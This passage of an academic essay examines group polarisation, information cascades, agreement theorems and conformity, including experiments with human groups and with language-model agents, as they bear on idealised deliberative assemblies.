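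The result shows that discussion does not have to make groups more extreme, but the polls differ from the Colorado groups in so many ways that it is hard to know why their results differed. Random assignment mixes people with different views, which should balance the argument pool. The moderators, the briefing materials and the absence of a joint decision may each have helped too. The groups that did polarise were also not all failures, since people who have hardly thought about an issue often hold views near the middle, and learning more can give them good reason to move away from it.

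Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, kept most of these procedures but put like-minded people together. The experiment, published as *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, took place in Finland in 2012 and was about immigration. The researchers surveyed a random sample, left out people with moderate views, and assigned the rest, who wanted either less immigration or more, to like-minded or mixed groups. The 207 participants heard a factual briefing and then talked in groups of around eight for about four hours, including lunch. A moderator read out rules about giving reasons and respecting others' opinions. A control group of 369 people only filled in the surveys.

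On the scale the researchers used, 0 is most opposed to immigration, 14 is most in favour and 7 is the midpoint.

| Initial view and setting | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less immigration, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 |
| Less immigration, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 |
| Less immigration, control | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 |
| More immigration, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 |
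| More immigration, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 |
| More immigration, control | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 |

People who wanted less immigration moved towards the middle even when everybody in the room agreed with them. Ten of the 42 had crossed the midpoint by the end of the day. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the rules of deliberation curb polarisation.

The control group makes this less clear. Its members talked to nobody, yet those on both sides moved about half a point towards the middle. We would expect some of this movement if the researchers chose people for their strong answers to one survey, because some of those answers would have been stronger than usual. The like-minded opponents of immigration moved only about 0.2 points further towards the middle than the control group. The like-minded supporters ended up about 0.8 points further from the middle than they would have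 if they had moved as the control group did. On this reading, discussion made the supporters' enclaves more extreme and had little effect on the opponents'. Neither reading is secure, because there were only five enclaves of opponents, and the opponents who failed to turn up had held stronger views than those who came.

Participants' average share of correct answers on immigration also rose from 43 to 63 per cent, by similar amounts in every kind of group. But neither what people knew nor how much they learned explained who changed their minds. Among opponents of immigration, having an immigrant in the group did help to explain it. Perhaps meeting an immigrant gave them a reason that a quiz would not measure, or made them reluctant to seem unkind.

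*Deliberation and Polarization* describes a laboratory experiment on a moral choice. The 216 participants, deciding in like-minded or mixed groups, divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion consistently moved their choices towards standards of fairness, contrary to theories about enclaves. But people dividing money may have a fair split in mind that even selfish members recognise, and there is no equally obvious compromise on whether people should be able to give up their capacity for grief.

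This suggests that procedure matters a great deal and that only some groups tend to shift outward. It doesn't follow that groups should stay near the middle. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017), which discusses a Finnish experiment about immigration, disputes the common assumption that polarisation is suspicious and moderation desirable. A simple calculation supports its objection.

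### When a group should become more extreme

Five people each think there is a 50 per cent chance that a well is contaminated. Each then reads a laboratory report and correctly raises that estimate to 70 per cent. They meet and discover that they agree. How confident should they be now?

Suppose first that they read five different reports, on five separate samples, and that errors in one report make errors in another no more likely. A probability of 70 per cent corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, so each report multiplies the odds of contamination by 7/3. Starting from even odds, all five together give

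(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1, or about 98.6 per cent.

If they all read the same report, the discussion reveals nothing new, so they should stay at 70 per cent. If three of them read one report and two read another, they have two pieces of evidence, and their odds should be (7/3)² to 1, or about 84 per cent.

A group that goes from 70 to 98.6 per cent has polarised, since it started above the neutral point of 50 and moved further up. This move is right if the group had five separate reports, but a serious mistake if it had only one, because it then counted the same evidence five times. An observer who saw only the members' opinions before and after the meeting could not tell which had happened.

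Repetition can make the mistake much worse. Suppose the five people had separate reports and have correctly reached 98.6 per cent. In a second round, each treats the others' new confidence as fresh evidence. The odds rise to (7/3)²⁵, about 1.6 billion to 1, although nobody has tested any more water. A long deliberation gives people more opportunities to make this mistake, so unlimited time does not protect them from it.

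Perfect reasoners would never count a report twice if they knew it was the same one. To know this, they have to tell each other where their confidence comes from. If each member announces only a number, even a perfect reasoner can't work out whether the group should be at 70 or at 98.6 per cent.

Some proposals fill an assembly with copies of one person. Copies who have read the same things and think alike are like several people relying on one report. Their agreement adds very little evidence, however many of them there are. Copies who studied different things would contribute some independent evidence, but they would still share any blind spots they began with.

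How the members were selected also matters. Suppose a thousand people each read a separate report, and each report points the right way 70 per cent of the time. About 700 reports will indicate contamination if the well is contaminated, and about 300 will if it is clean. In either case, an organiser who wants a like-minded group can easily find five worried people. A member who knows this should stay 70 per cent confident that the well is contaminated, as her own report warrants. The other four reports are genuine and separate from hers, but they agree with hers because of how the organiser chose the group. An enclave can therefore be overconfident even when every argument in it is sound.

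### Rational agents who still move apart

Several models suggest that better reasoning would not always remove the polarisation that remains after correct pooling. These models mostly concern people who move away from each other, which is a split rather than a shift, but they still show what good reasoning can and cannot do.

In 2014, Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that two people can see the same evidence, follow the rules of probability, and change their minds in opposite directions. Suppose that a government agency is either honest, in which case its reports are right 80 per cent of the time, or hostile to the truth, in which case they are right 20 per cent of the time. Ann is 90 per cent sure that it is honest, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it is hostile. Both start out 50 per cent confident that a policy works. If the agency reports that it does, Ann should become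 74 per cent confident, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. By the same calculation, Ben should become 26 per cent confident.

They move apart because they already disagree about something else, in this case whether the agency is honest. If the report bore only on the policy and they agreed about how reliable it was, it would move them in the same direction. More information could bring them back together if it settled whether the agency was honest. But sometimes the underlying disagreement is about something evidence does not settle, such as how far to trust moral intuitions about strange cases, and two well-informed people could then keep drawing opposite lessons from the same thought experiment.

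The philosopher Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) instead gave their simulated deliberators limited memory. The agents exchange reasons for and against a claim, and each agent's opinion depends on the reasons she remembers. When her memory is full, she has to forget a reason. If agents tend to forget reasons that conflict with their overall views, they gradually lose the case for the other side, and the group tends to divide into camps. Singer and his colleagues argue that forgetting in this way is rational when memory is limited, since a reason that conflicts with most of what one knows is more likely to be misleading.

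Polarisation here depends on the agents' limited memory. Agents who could remember every reason would not need a policy for forgetting, and they would agree once they had heard all the same reasons, if they weighed them alike. Of the known causes of polarisation, limited memory is the one that idealisation removes most cleanly. Yudkowsky's people, who think faster and better, would presumably remember more too, but Carlsmith's ghost has unlimited patience and an ordinary mind, so it might well forget things over a thousand years.

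Kevin Dorst argued in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that even a predictable drift can be rational, contrary to the standard view. On that view, if I know that tomorrow's discussion will leave me more convinced of A, whatever people say, I should become more convinced now. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of A may end up at 98.6 per cent after talking to others, but she might also have met people whose reports pointed the other way, and beforehand she should expect to stay at 70 on average.

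Dorst's exception depends on ambiguous evidence, by which he means evidence that leaves a rational person unsure how confident she ought to be. He uses the example of looking for a word that would complete a string of letters with gaps. Suppose that half of all strings have a solution, and that a person finds it half of the time when there is one. If she finds a word, she is certain. If she fails, the standard calculation says that she should drop to one in three, and her average over many strings is still 50 per cent:

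¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½.

But a failed search is hard to interpret, because the string may look promising in a way she can't identify. If she drops only to 40 per cent when she fails, her average confidence rises to 55 per cent. Dorst argues that such a drift can be reasonable, because she can still expect each search to make her opinions more accurate. Someone who searched for flaws in arguments against A would drift towards A in the same way, because finding a flaw is clear evidence while failing to find one is ambiguous.

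The drift Dorst describes would disappear if an idealisation made people such good reasoners that no argument was ever ambiguous to them and they always knew exactly what their evidence supported. Making them much better reasoners than us would not be enough if their questions also became harder, as they probably would in an assembly deciding what the long-term future should contain.

On the standard view, predictable drift is also a warning sign. If designers can predict from an assembly's initial lean that discussion will push it further in that direction, its members can predict this too, and fully rational members with clear evidence would already have allowed for it. Predictable drift therefore means either that the members have made a mistake or that their evidence is ambiguous in Dorst's sense.

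### Does full information empty the pool?

On a question of fact, giving everyone all the relevant information should stop persuasive arguments from causing polarisation, because members who already know every argument on both sides cannot hear a new one. Social comparison could continue, since people would still know who was keener than whom. Removing that would require better motives.

Questions of value are harder, because people have to invent some of the arguments. Somebody who thinks an AI should help people lose their capacity for grief might imagine a father too grief-stricken to look after his children, while somebody who disagrees might imagine a funeral at which nobody feels anything. Either case might change a well-informed person's mind, though neither is a fact she would already have known.

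Suppose a hundred members know all the facts, and 60 lean towards helping while 40 lean against it. Each member comes up with one new argument a year for their own side. After one year there are 60 arguments for helping and 40 against, a margin of 20. After ten years there are 600 and 400, a margin of 200. If members' confidence depends on the margin, the assembly becomes more extreme the longer it talks, but if it depends on the proportion, which is still three to two, talking longer has no effect. If the 600 arguments are variations on five ideas, counting them separately repeats the mistake of the people who all read one report about the well, though it is much harder to tell whether two moral arguments are the same than whether two people read the same report.

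Mock jurors are in a somewhat similar position. They all consider the same case, and they can disagree about a company's punishment without having different facts about the company. Their severity ratings still became more extreme, so giving a group a common set of facts about a case is not enough to prevent polarisation. This does not prove that fully informed people would polarise, since ordinary jurors forget things and want to fit in.

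Full information also does not settle how much weight each consideration should have. Sobel's objections to ideal advisers suggest that a person's experiences, and the order they come in, may shape those weights. If an assembly leans one way because of the lives its members have led, discussion could strengthen that lean even when every member is fully informed.

The best reply is that idealised deliberators would know all this. They would know which way they leaned, and if they wanted to get the answer right, they would spend more of their time looking for arguments on the other side. I think this is a good reply for Yudkowsky's people, who are more like the people they wish to be. But it relies on better motives and a better division of labour, not better information, so a proposal that supplied only facts and time could not use it.

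### A test with language-model agents

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tried to produce group polarisation in groups of language-model agents, partly following Moscovici and Zavalloni's design. Four agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, and discussed a question until they agreed. Each then gave its own final rating. The researchers ran this in 24 configurations, which differed in the wording of the instructions and in which of three models was used for all the agents.

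The groups did not polarise when left to themselves. The average rating moved slightly towards neutral (−0.09). In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, which looks like a compromise between the starting positions.

The researchers then added one sentence to every agent's profile, with different sentences representing different causes of polarisation, and compared each result with an otherwise identical run. To test the role of persuasive arguments, one sentence told agents that they found it easier to agree with an argument they had not heard before. The average shift was 0.19 points higher with this sentence, but the result was too uncertain to establish an effect. The results also did not establish an effect of telling agents that they cared about the question or that it was a matter of fact. Only the sentence about conformity had an established effect. Agents told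 that they would rather not hold the group up ended 0.23 points lower than they otherwise would have, as Liu and colleagues had predicted.

More discussion did not make the agents' opinions more extreme. When the added sentence encouraged them to say what they really thought, they took about six turns per discussion instead of two and a half, but their ratings hardly moved.

This is weak evidence against the persuasive-arguments explanation in people. The experiment gave the agents different starting ratings but not different arguments, and all four agents in a run used the same underlying model, so they may have had little to teach one another. If so, they resembled the five people who had all read the same report, and staying near 1.5 was roughly what they should have done. A better test would give each agent a few arguments that the others lacked and vary how many of those arguments favoured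 the same side.

The results also depended on wording. With one version of the agents' profiles and no added sentence, the average shift was −0.44 instead of −0.09. That difference is larger than the effect of any of the five mechanisms tested.

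## Information cascades

An information cascade can happen when people give no reasons and see only what others chose before them, whereas group polarisation usually starts with what members say to one another. The group can end up wrong even though its members had enough evidence between them to get the answer right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and the economist Abhijit Banerjee did so in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* the same year. The people in these models reason perfectly and have no wish to fit in, so an assembly can't avoid cascades just by having members who reason better.

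### How rational people come to ignore their own evidence

Suppose that one of two verdicts, A or B, is correct, and that each is equally likely at the start. The members of an assembly speak one at a time, and each names the verdict she thinks more likely. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else has, which points to the correct verdict with probability 2/3. Errors in different members' signals are independent. Members hear the earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them, and a member who finds A and B equally likely tosses a coin.

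Ann speaks first. Her signal is her only information, so she follows it and says A. Everybody can now tell that her signal favoured A.

Bob speaks second. If his signal also favours A, he says A. If it favours B, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol has heard Ann and Bob both say A. Ann's verdict makes the odds on A 2 to 1. Bob's verdict is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. He had a 5/6 chance of saying A if A is correct and a 2/3 chance if B is correct, so his verdict multiplies the odds by 5/4, to 2.5 to 1. If Carol's signal favours B, it halves the odds to 1.25 to 1, still in favour of A. She therefore says A whatever her signal.

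The fourth member learns nothing from Carol, because she would have said A whatever her signal was. He faces the same odds of 2.5 to 1 and says A too, and so does everyone after him. Even a million members' agreement would rest only on the evidence Carol had before she looked at her own signal.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their verdicts cancel out and Carol is in the position Ann was in. The process starts again with each new pair until both members of a pair agree. If A is correct, both say A with probability 5/9, both say B with probability 2/9, and they disagree with probability 2/9. The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore

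(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

If 101 members showed one another their signals and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Even three members doing this would be right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a cascade of any size.

| Chance that a signal is right | Chance of a wrong verdict: one member alone | Cascade | Majority of 101 shared signals |
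|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 67% | 33% | 29% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Speaking order can decide the outcome. If the first two members have signals for A and the next two have signals for B, everyone says A, but if the same four speak in the opposite order, everyone says B. In a large assembly where 58 per cent of members have signals for A, a random speaking order would lead to A about 60 per cent of the time. The hundred runs about grief split in the same proportion, so a cascade could produce that result without anyone reasoning incorrectly.

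Banerjee gave a more extreme example. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, and everybody knows that the first has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for the second restaurant, but the person who chooses first has evidence for the first restaurant and goes there. The next person's evidence cancels hers, so he relies on the 51 per cent and makes the same choice. He would have done so whatever his evidence, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. This is also true of everyone after them, so all hundred eat at the first restaurant.

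A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can break it. If somebody reads out one new signal for B, the odds fall from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1, and the next member's own signal matters again. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate the effect for a line of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75 per cent of the time. With no public evidence, the line ends in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one public signal along the way raises this to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent. A long deliberation would therefore correct itself if independent evidence kept arriving in public. That might happen on a question of fact, but it is less clear where such evidence would come from if members had settled into agreement on whether people should be able to give up grief.

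### What better members would change

Better reasoning can even make wrong cascades slightly more likely. If members who are torn trust their own signal a little too much, and follow it instead of tossing a coin, Bob's verdict reveals his signal exactly and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 29 to 20 per cent. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of work on these models, describes a version in which a single overconfident member's mistake helps everyone who speaks after her.

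Better information helps if everyone gets it, as the table shows, but giving it to only one member can do harm. Suppose Ann's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's. If Bob's signal conflicts with hers, he follows her instead of tossing a coin, and so does everybody else. The assembly then relies on Ann's signal alone, and its chance of being wrong rises from 29 per cent to about 33. A public briefing that is slightly more accurate than the private signals has the same effect if the members hear it before they begin. A much more accurate briefing would help, because its accuracy would make up for the signals that members stopped using. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that, according to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, which keeps the best-informed member from deciding the matter by voting first.

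Members with better motives could reveal more of what they know. Carol says A because it is her best guess, without considering what later speakers could learn from her signal. If she cared about the final verdict, she would say B whenever her signal favoured B, even if she thought A more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that altruistic agents could use their choices to pass on private information efficiently. This should be easy in an assembly, where an interim verdict has no consequences of its own. A desire to protect one's reputation would discourage it, but cascades can form without that desire, so removing it would not be enough to prevent them. Members would also have to want later speakers to be well informed, and understand that following the others withholds information from them.

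Members who can only say A or B hide most of what they know, but adding a third option, "undecided", can make them reveal even less. In one of the survey's examples, members place their verdict on a scale from 0 (certainly B) to 1 (certainly A), and their loss is the square of the distance from the truth. Signals are right 70 per cent of the time. If the only options are 0 and 1, the first member follows her signal, with an expected loss of 0.3. If she can also choose ½, she does so whatever her signal, because her expected loss is then only 0.25. Her verdict therefore tells the others nothing about her signal, and everyone after her also chooses ½. The assembly is unanimously undecided about a question that its members' evidence could have settled.

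With five options instead of three, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, even 49 options are no better than three. Cascades generally disappear when members can report any probability, because a small difference in evidence then produces a small difference in the report. Banerjee's main model is an exception because, although members can choose any point on a line, only the exact right point earns anything, so moving slightly away from someone else's choice is never worthwhile.

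Cascades also disappear if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be, because somebody will eventually have evidence strong enough to justify breaking the agreement, however long it has lasted. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that such a group eventually settles on the truth, though it may learn so slowly that nobody could tell it from a group that had stopped learning. The result fails if members must spend any time, effort or money to get a private signal, because they then stop looking for one. A deliberator with unlimited time and patience, such as Carlsmith's ghost, might not mind the effort, so those traits would be an advantage here.

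### Urns and songs

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark, and another held two dark and one light. The experimenters chose one urn at random. Students then took turns drawing a ball from it, looking at the ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each ball therefore indicated the correct urn two times in three. Students earned money for guessing correctly and nothing for agreeing with one another.

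Cascades formed in roughly seven in ten rounds where the draws made one possible, and some were wrong. The students saw one another's guesses, so a wish to agree could have contributed, but they had a clear financial reason to follow others only when it made sense. But when Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from many later experiments in 2010, he found that people went against their own signal less often than they should have. Excessive faith in their own evidence seems to protect people somewhat from cascades, and idealisation would presumably remove this fault.

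The Music Lab experiment, by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006), concerned something closer to a question of value than the urn question, which has a right answer. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The others were each in one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world.

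Popular songs became more popular in the worlds with counts, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. Success varied more when the site listed songs in order of popularity than when it arranged them at random.

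Salganik and his colleagues showed that the worlds diverged, but not that a cascade in the strict sense was responsible. People may take a song's popularity as evidence that it is good, they may want to like what others like, or they may just click on whatever is at the top. The experiment does show that agreement within a world is poor evidence of what its members would have chosen alone. However, Arnout van de Rijt's 2022 reanalysis of the data found that popularity moved closer to the songs' appeal as choices accumulated. People could listen before they downloaded, so they were still using some evidence of their own.

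### When people exchange opinions until they agree

Besides giving a verdict, members of an assembly could say how confident they were, listen to one another and revise their opinions. Under some conditions, rational people who do this must end up agreeing.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved the central theorem. Suppose two rational people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. They then learn different things, and each forms an opinion about some claim. If these opinions are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the opinions must be equal.

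Under Aumann's agreement theorem, two people can hold the same opinion for quite different reasons, without having learned each other's evidence. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982), the two people state their probabilities in turn and revise them until they stop changing. They always reach agreement if there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence, but they may agree on a different probability from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence.

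Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Ann says 50 per cent. She would have said this whether she saw heads or tails, so Bob learns nothing about her coin and also says 50 per cent. They agree at once and have no reason to say more. If each had said "heads" or "tails" instead, both would have known whether the coins matched.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. Suppose Bob's coin instead lands heads 51 per cent of the time. Ann will then say 51 per cent if she sees heads and 49 per cent if she sees tails, and Bob can work out what she saw. Almost any imbalance has this effect, so in the model a single exchange of probabilities nearly always reveals all the private information.

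This depends on members stating exact probabilities and being able to work backwards from them. If Ann rounds to the nearest ten, she says 50 in both cases and Bob learns nothing. A LessWrong review with the same title, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, points out that a human listener often can't use even an exact number, because he can't tell what a confidence of 70 per cent implies about the evidence behind it. The reviewer concludes that people need to share observations and analysis. Idealised members might be much better at working backwards, so better reasoning would help here. They would still need to know what evidence the other person could have seen and what she would have said in each case, which is a lot to know about someone's moral experience.

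A discussion can also appear finished before it is. In *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), two perfectly rational people each state a probability of 25 per cent, repeat it, and then both say 75 per cent. Each repetition rules out some possibilities, because the speaker would have said something else with different evidence. An assembly that stopped when opinions stopped moving would have recorded 25 per cent as its considered view. The paper also proves that two rational people could produce any finite sequence of stated probabilities, except one in which a person claims complete certainty and the next statement differs. A transcript of opinions without reasons therefore gives very little evidence of how well the members were reasoning.

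Aumann's theorem also makes the strong assumption that people share a prior. Copies of one person might start with the same prior, but people with different upbringings may not. If they disagree about how much weight to give to suffering before hearing any evidence, the theorem does not imply that they will converge.

### A crowd that learns no faster than four people

In the simplest cascade model, everyone speaks once. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) shows that members can be slow to abandon a wrong consensus even when they meet repeatedly and keep gathering evidence between meetings. In each period of its model, every member receives a new private signal, chooses the option she thinks best and sees what everybody else chose. The model assumes that nobody gains from agreeing with the others.

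The chance that a member chooses wrongly still shrinks towards zero. For someone working alone, it falls roughly as e^(−*rt*), where *t* is the number of periods and the rate *r* depends on how informative the signals are. If *n* members share their signals, the rate is *n* times as high. If they see only one another's choices, the rate has an upper limit that does not depend on *n*. When signals follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the limit is 4*r*. In the long run, four people who share their signals therefore do better than any number who only watch one another. With a thousand members, at most 0.4 per cent of the private information reaches the group.

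A wrong consensus can form by chance in the first few periods. Each member then sees everybody else continuing to support it, which looks like strong evidence, so she needs unusually strong signals before she will dissent. But the others are continuing for the same reason. Harel and colleagues prove that if such a consensus lasts long enough, each member's own signals will almost certainly point strongly to the right answer. Even then, it is rational for each member to go along with the group.

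Slow learning matters less in some large groups. If each new member brings as much evidence as the last, a big enough group will almost certainly be right by the second period, because the first choices are independent and their majority is reliable. *Rational Groupthink* also covers a harder case, in which the total evidence is fixed and adding members divides it into smaller pieces. If members shared all their signals, the group would be right about 84 per cent of the time after one period and 99.9 per cent after nine. If members of a large group see only each other's choices, everyone will probably still be following the first period's majority in the ninth, so the group's chance of being right stays at 84 per cent or less. An assembly of copies is more like this second case, because extra copies add little evidence.

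Other results are more favourable to repeated discussion. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) describes a theorem by Elchanan Mossel, Allan Sly and Omer Tamuz in which each person gets one signal at the start, and people then repeatedly see one another's best guesses. As the network grows, they almost certainly learn the truth. Each first guess depends only on that person's own signal, so the group has many independent opinions before anyone can follow anyone else, whereas in the cascade model only Ann's opinion is certain to be independent.

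Harel and colleagues assume that members always choose what looks best now, and never choose something to inform the others. They suspect the result would hold without this assumption, but they have not proved it. Members would avoid the problem entirely if they told the others whenever their own evidence pointed against the choice they were making.

### Can members pool their moral intuitions?

That sentence would also end the cascade that began with Carol. Once she reports a signal for B, the odds fall to 1.25 to 1 and the next speaker's evidence matters again. If everyone did this, the assembly would become the group of 101 that is almost never wrong. But this works only if members can communicate their signals fully and do so honestly, and if listeners can trace each signal to its source so that they do not count the same evidence twice.

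A ball drawn from an urn easily meets all these conditions. Suppose instead that Carol nursed a dying parent, and since then it has seemed to her that a person who could not grieve would have lost something important. She can report this impression and how strong it is, but such a report is close to a verdict. The others need to know what about the experience led her to it, and whether it would have led them to the same view. If Sobel is right that some lives can only be judged by living them, Carol's description leaves out part of the signal.

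A simulated assembly could try to solve this by giving the other members her memories, though Sobel's doubts about remembered lives apply too. Less ambitiously, whoever runs the assembly could read each member's confidence directly from the simulation. This would correct for members who exaggerate their confidence or keep quiet about it, but the others still wouldn't know how much weight that confidence deserved.

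Honesty is the easiest condition for an idealisation to secure, but a sincere report may still not be a private signal. Unlike the colour of a drawn ball, how Carol's experience seems to her may well change when she hears two admired people say that grief is pointless. If she then reports that she has no strong feeling either way, she is telling the truth, but the assembly has lost her evidence. To preserve it, she would have to record her intuition before hearing anyone else's, and even then she would already have been influenced by her friends and teachers.

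Tracing sources is probably the hardest. Two members who think grief is valuable may both have got the idea, without knowing it, from the same novel or from a religion that neither still believes in. Better memory would help them find sources they once knew, and an AI with a detailed model of each person might find others. But if an intuition comes partly from a shared human nature, partly from a shared culture and partly from one person's life, there may be no clear way to count the independent pieces of evidence it contains.

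A subjectivist can define the chance of a wrong cascade only if the signals are evidence about something other than an independent moral truth, such as what the members would conclude on careful reflection. Either way, a verdict that depends on speaking order would fail the working test.

Cascades are most dangerous when members have run out of arguments and have to say which consideration seems weightier to them. A cascade at that stage could decide the verdict even after an excellent discussion. The danger is smaller while members are exchanging arguments, because they can usually state an argument in full, and others can check it without knowing who thought of it. It is also smaller when they pool facts about what happens to people who do not grieve.

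### Herding among language-model agents

Researchers have recently looked for cascades in groups of language-model agents. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics, because most of the models could not process audio. Each agent had a short profile with a background and favourite genres. It chose four titles, read the lyrics and said which of the four it would recommend. For each model, they ran one world of 1,440 agents that could not see each other's choices, and sixteen worlds of 720 agents that could see how many recommendations each song had received. In eight of the sixteen, the songs also appeared in order of popularity.

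The agents followed one another more than people had. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far songs' shares of recommendations differ from the shares they get when agents choose independently. On average it was about nine times the human figure when songs appeared in random order, and four times when they appeared in order of popularity. Worlds with the same model and songs also ended up with different favourites. For all 13 models, when songs appeared in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did.

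People and models also differed in whether they recovered. Hashemi and colleagues measured how closely popularity matched independent appeal in the first and second halves of each run. For the people in the original Music Lab data, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. For the language models, it improved in some worlds and got worse in others, and when songs were listed in order of popularity, the average change was close to zero. Longer runs might have shown some recovery.

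The comparison with people is only rough. People listened to music and downloaded it, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also tended to pick songs near the top of a list whatever the counts, and most of the models did not, so the experiment may understate the difference in herding. Some of the agents' behaviour was also sensible, because an agent that can read only four sets of lyrics has reason to use other agents' recommendations to choose them. When the researchers let agents choose 12 titles, herding decreased, though the main patterns remained. But all the agents in each world ran on the same underlying model, and when they chose independently, random halves of the population gave almost identical results. Another agent's recommendation was therefore weak evidence of anything an agent could not have judged for itself by reading the lyrics.

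Models with higher scores on a general index of capability herded less. When songs appeared in order of popularity, the rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85, though the estimate is imprecise because there were only 13 models, several from the same developers. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as high. Even the perfect reasoners in the cascade model herd, because they follow earlier choices whenever the evidence in those choices outweighs their own. Greater capability may therefore remove only the herding that the evidence does not justify. The more capable models in this experiment did not reliably correct themselves.

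*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the original cascade model but adds a planner who decides how accurate each agent's private signal will be. An agent's choice reveals her signal only if the signal is at least as strong as the evidence in earlier choices. Carol would follow the others if her signal were right 67 per cent of the time, because earlier verdicts already make A 71 per cent likely. If the planner paid to raise her signal's accuracy to 75 per cent, she would follow her signal, and later agents would learn from her choice. A planner who wanted everyone to choose A could instead keep her signal too weak to break the consensus.

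Their planner can make the group's decisions much better or much worse, even though it cannot lie or select evidence, knows no more than the agents, and acts in full view of them. Designers of an idealised assembly would be in a similar position, since they would decide how much time and information each member had before speaking. When Arghal and colleagues used language models as both planner and agents, the planner behaved broadly as the theory predicted, but some important differences suggested that the models were not updating their beliefs by the rules of probability.

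Baumann and Starnini (2026) report a clearer departure in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They put 1,000 agents on a simulated social network and told each one how many of the accounts it followed supported a political post. The agent then decided whether to share the post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts supported a post, the probability that it shared the post was at most 1 per cent. When 20 of 100 did, the probability was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post. If each contact's choice were an independent and equally reliable vote on whether to share, agents should have been less likely to share in the second case, because 20 votes for and 80 against are much stronger evidence against sharing than 2 for and 8 against.

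However, the agents were told to act like social media users who wanted as much engagement as possible, rather than judge whether the posts were true, and all of them ran on one small model, Mistral 7B. The wording of the post also mattered. When one of its three contacts supported the post, an agent shared a post about the right to own a gun 82 per cent of the time, but each of the other three posts at most 23 per cent of the time.

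Baumann and Starnini could still predict how far a post would spread, because they had measured how a single agent responded to each number of contacts and supporters. Predictions based only on the fraction of supporters were inaccurate, especially on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. A designer who tested these agents in groups of ten would therefore underestimate how readily they followed a minority in a group of a hundred.

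## Conformity in human groups and in idealised ones

In the cascade model, Carol follows Ann and Bob because their verdicts are better evidence than she has herself. People also go along with a group when their own evidence is much better than Carol's, and sometimes even when they are sure the group is wrong. A rational agent who cared only about giving the right answer would never give one she thought false. So we might expect idealisation to remove conformity, even if it can't remove cascades.

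### Matching lines

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described experiments with groups of seven to nine male students. The experimenter showed them one card with a single line and another with three lines, and each student in turn said aloud which of the three matched the single line. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. But only one student in each group was a real subject. The rest were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer.

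The 123 subjects gave the group's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while a few did so on nearly every trial. Asch made the group's mistake more obvious, but some subjects still went along with it even when the lines differed by seven inches.

One opponent had little effect, with errors at 3.6 per cent. Two opponents raised errors to 13.6 per cent and three to 31.8 per cent, but adding more made little further difference. When one other person gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. They felt warmly towards this person but denied that he was the reason they had held out. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when a dissenter chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice.

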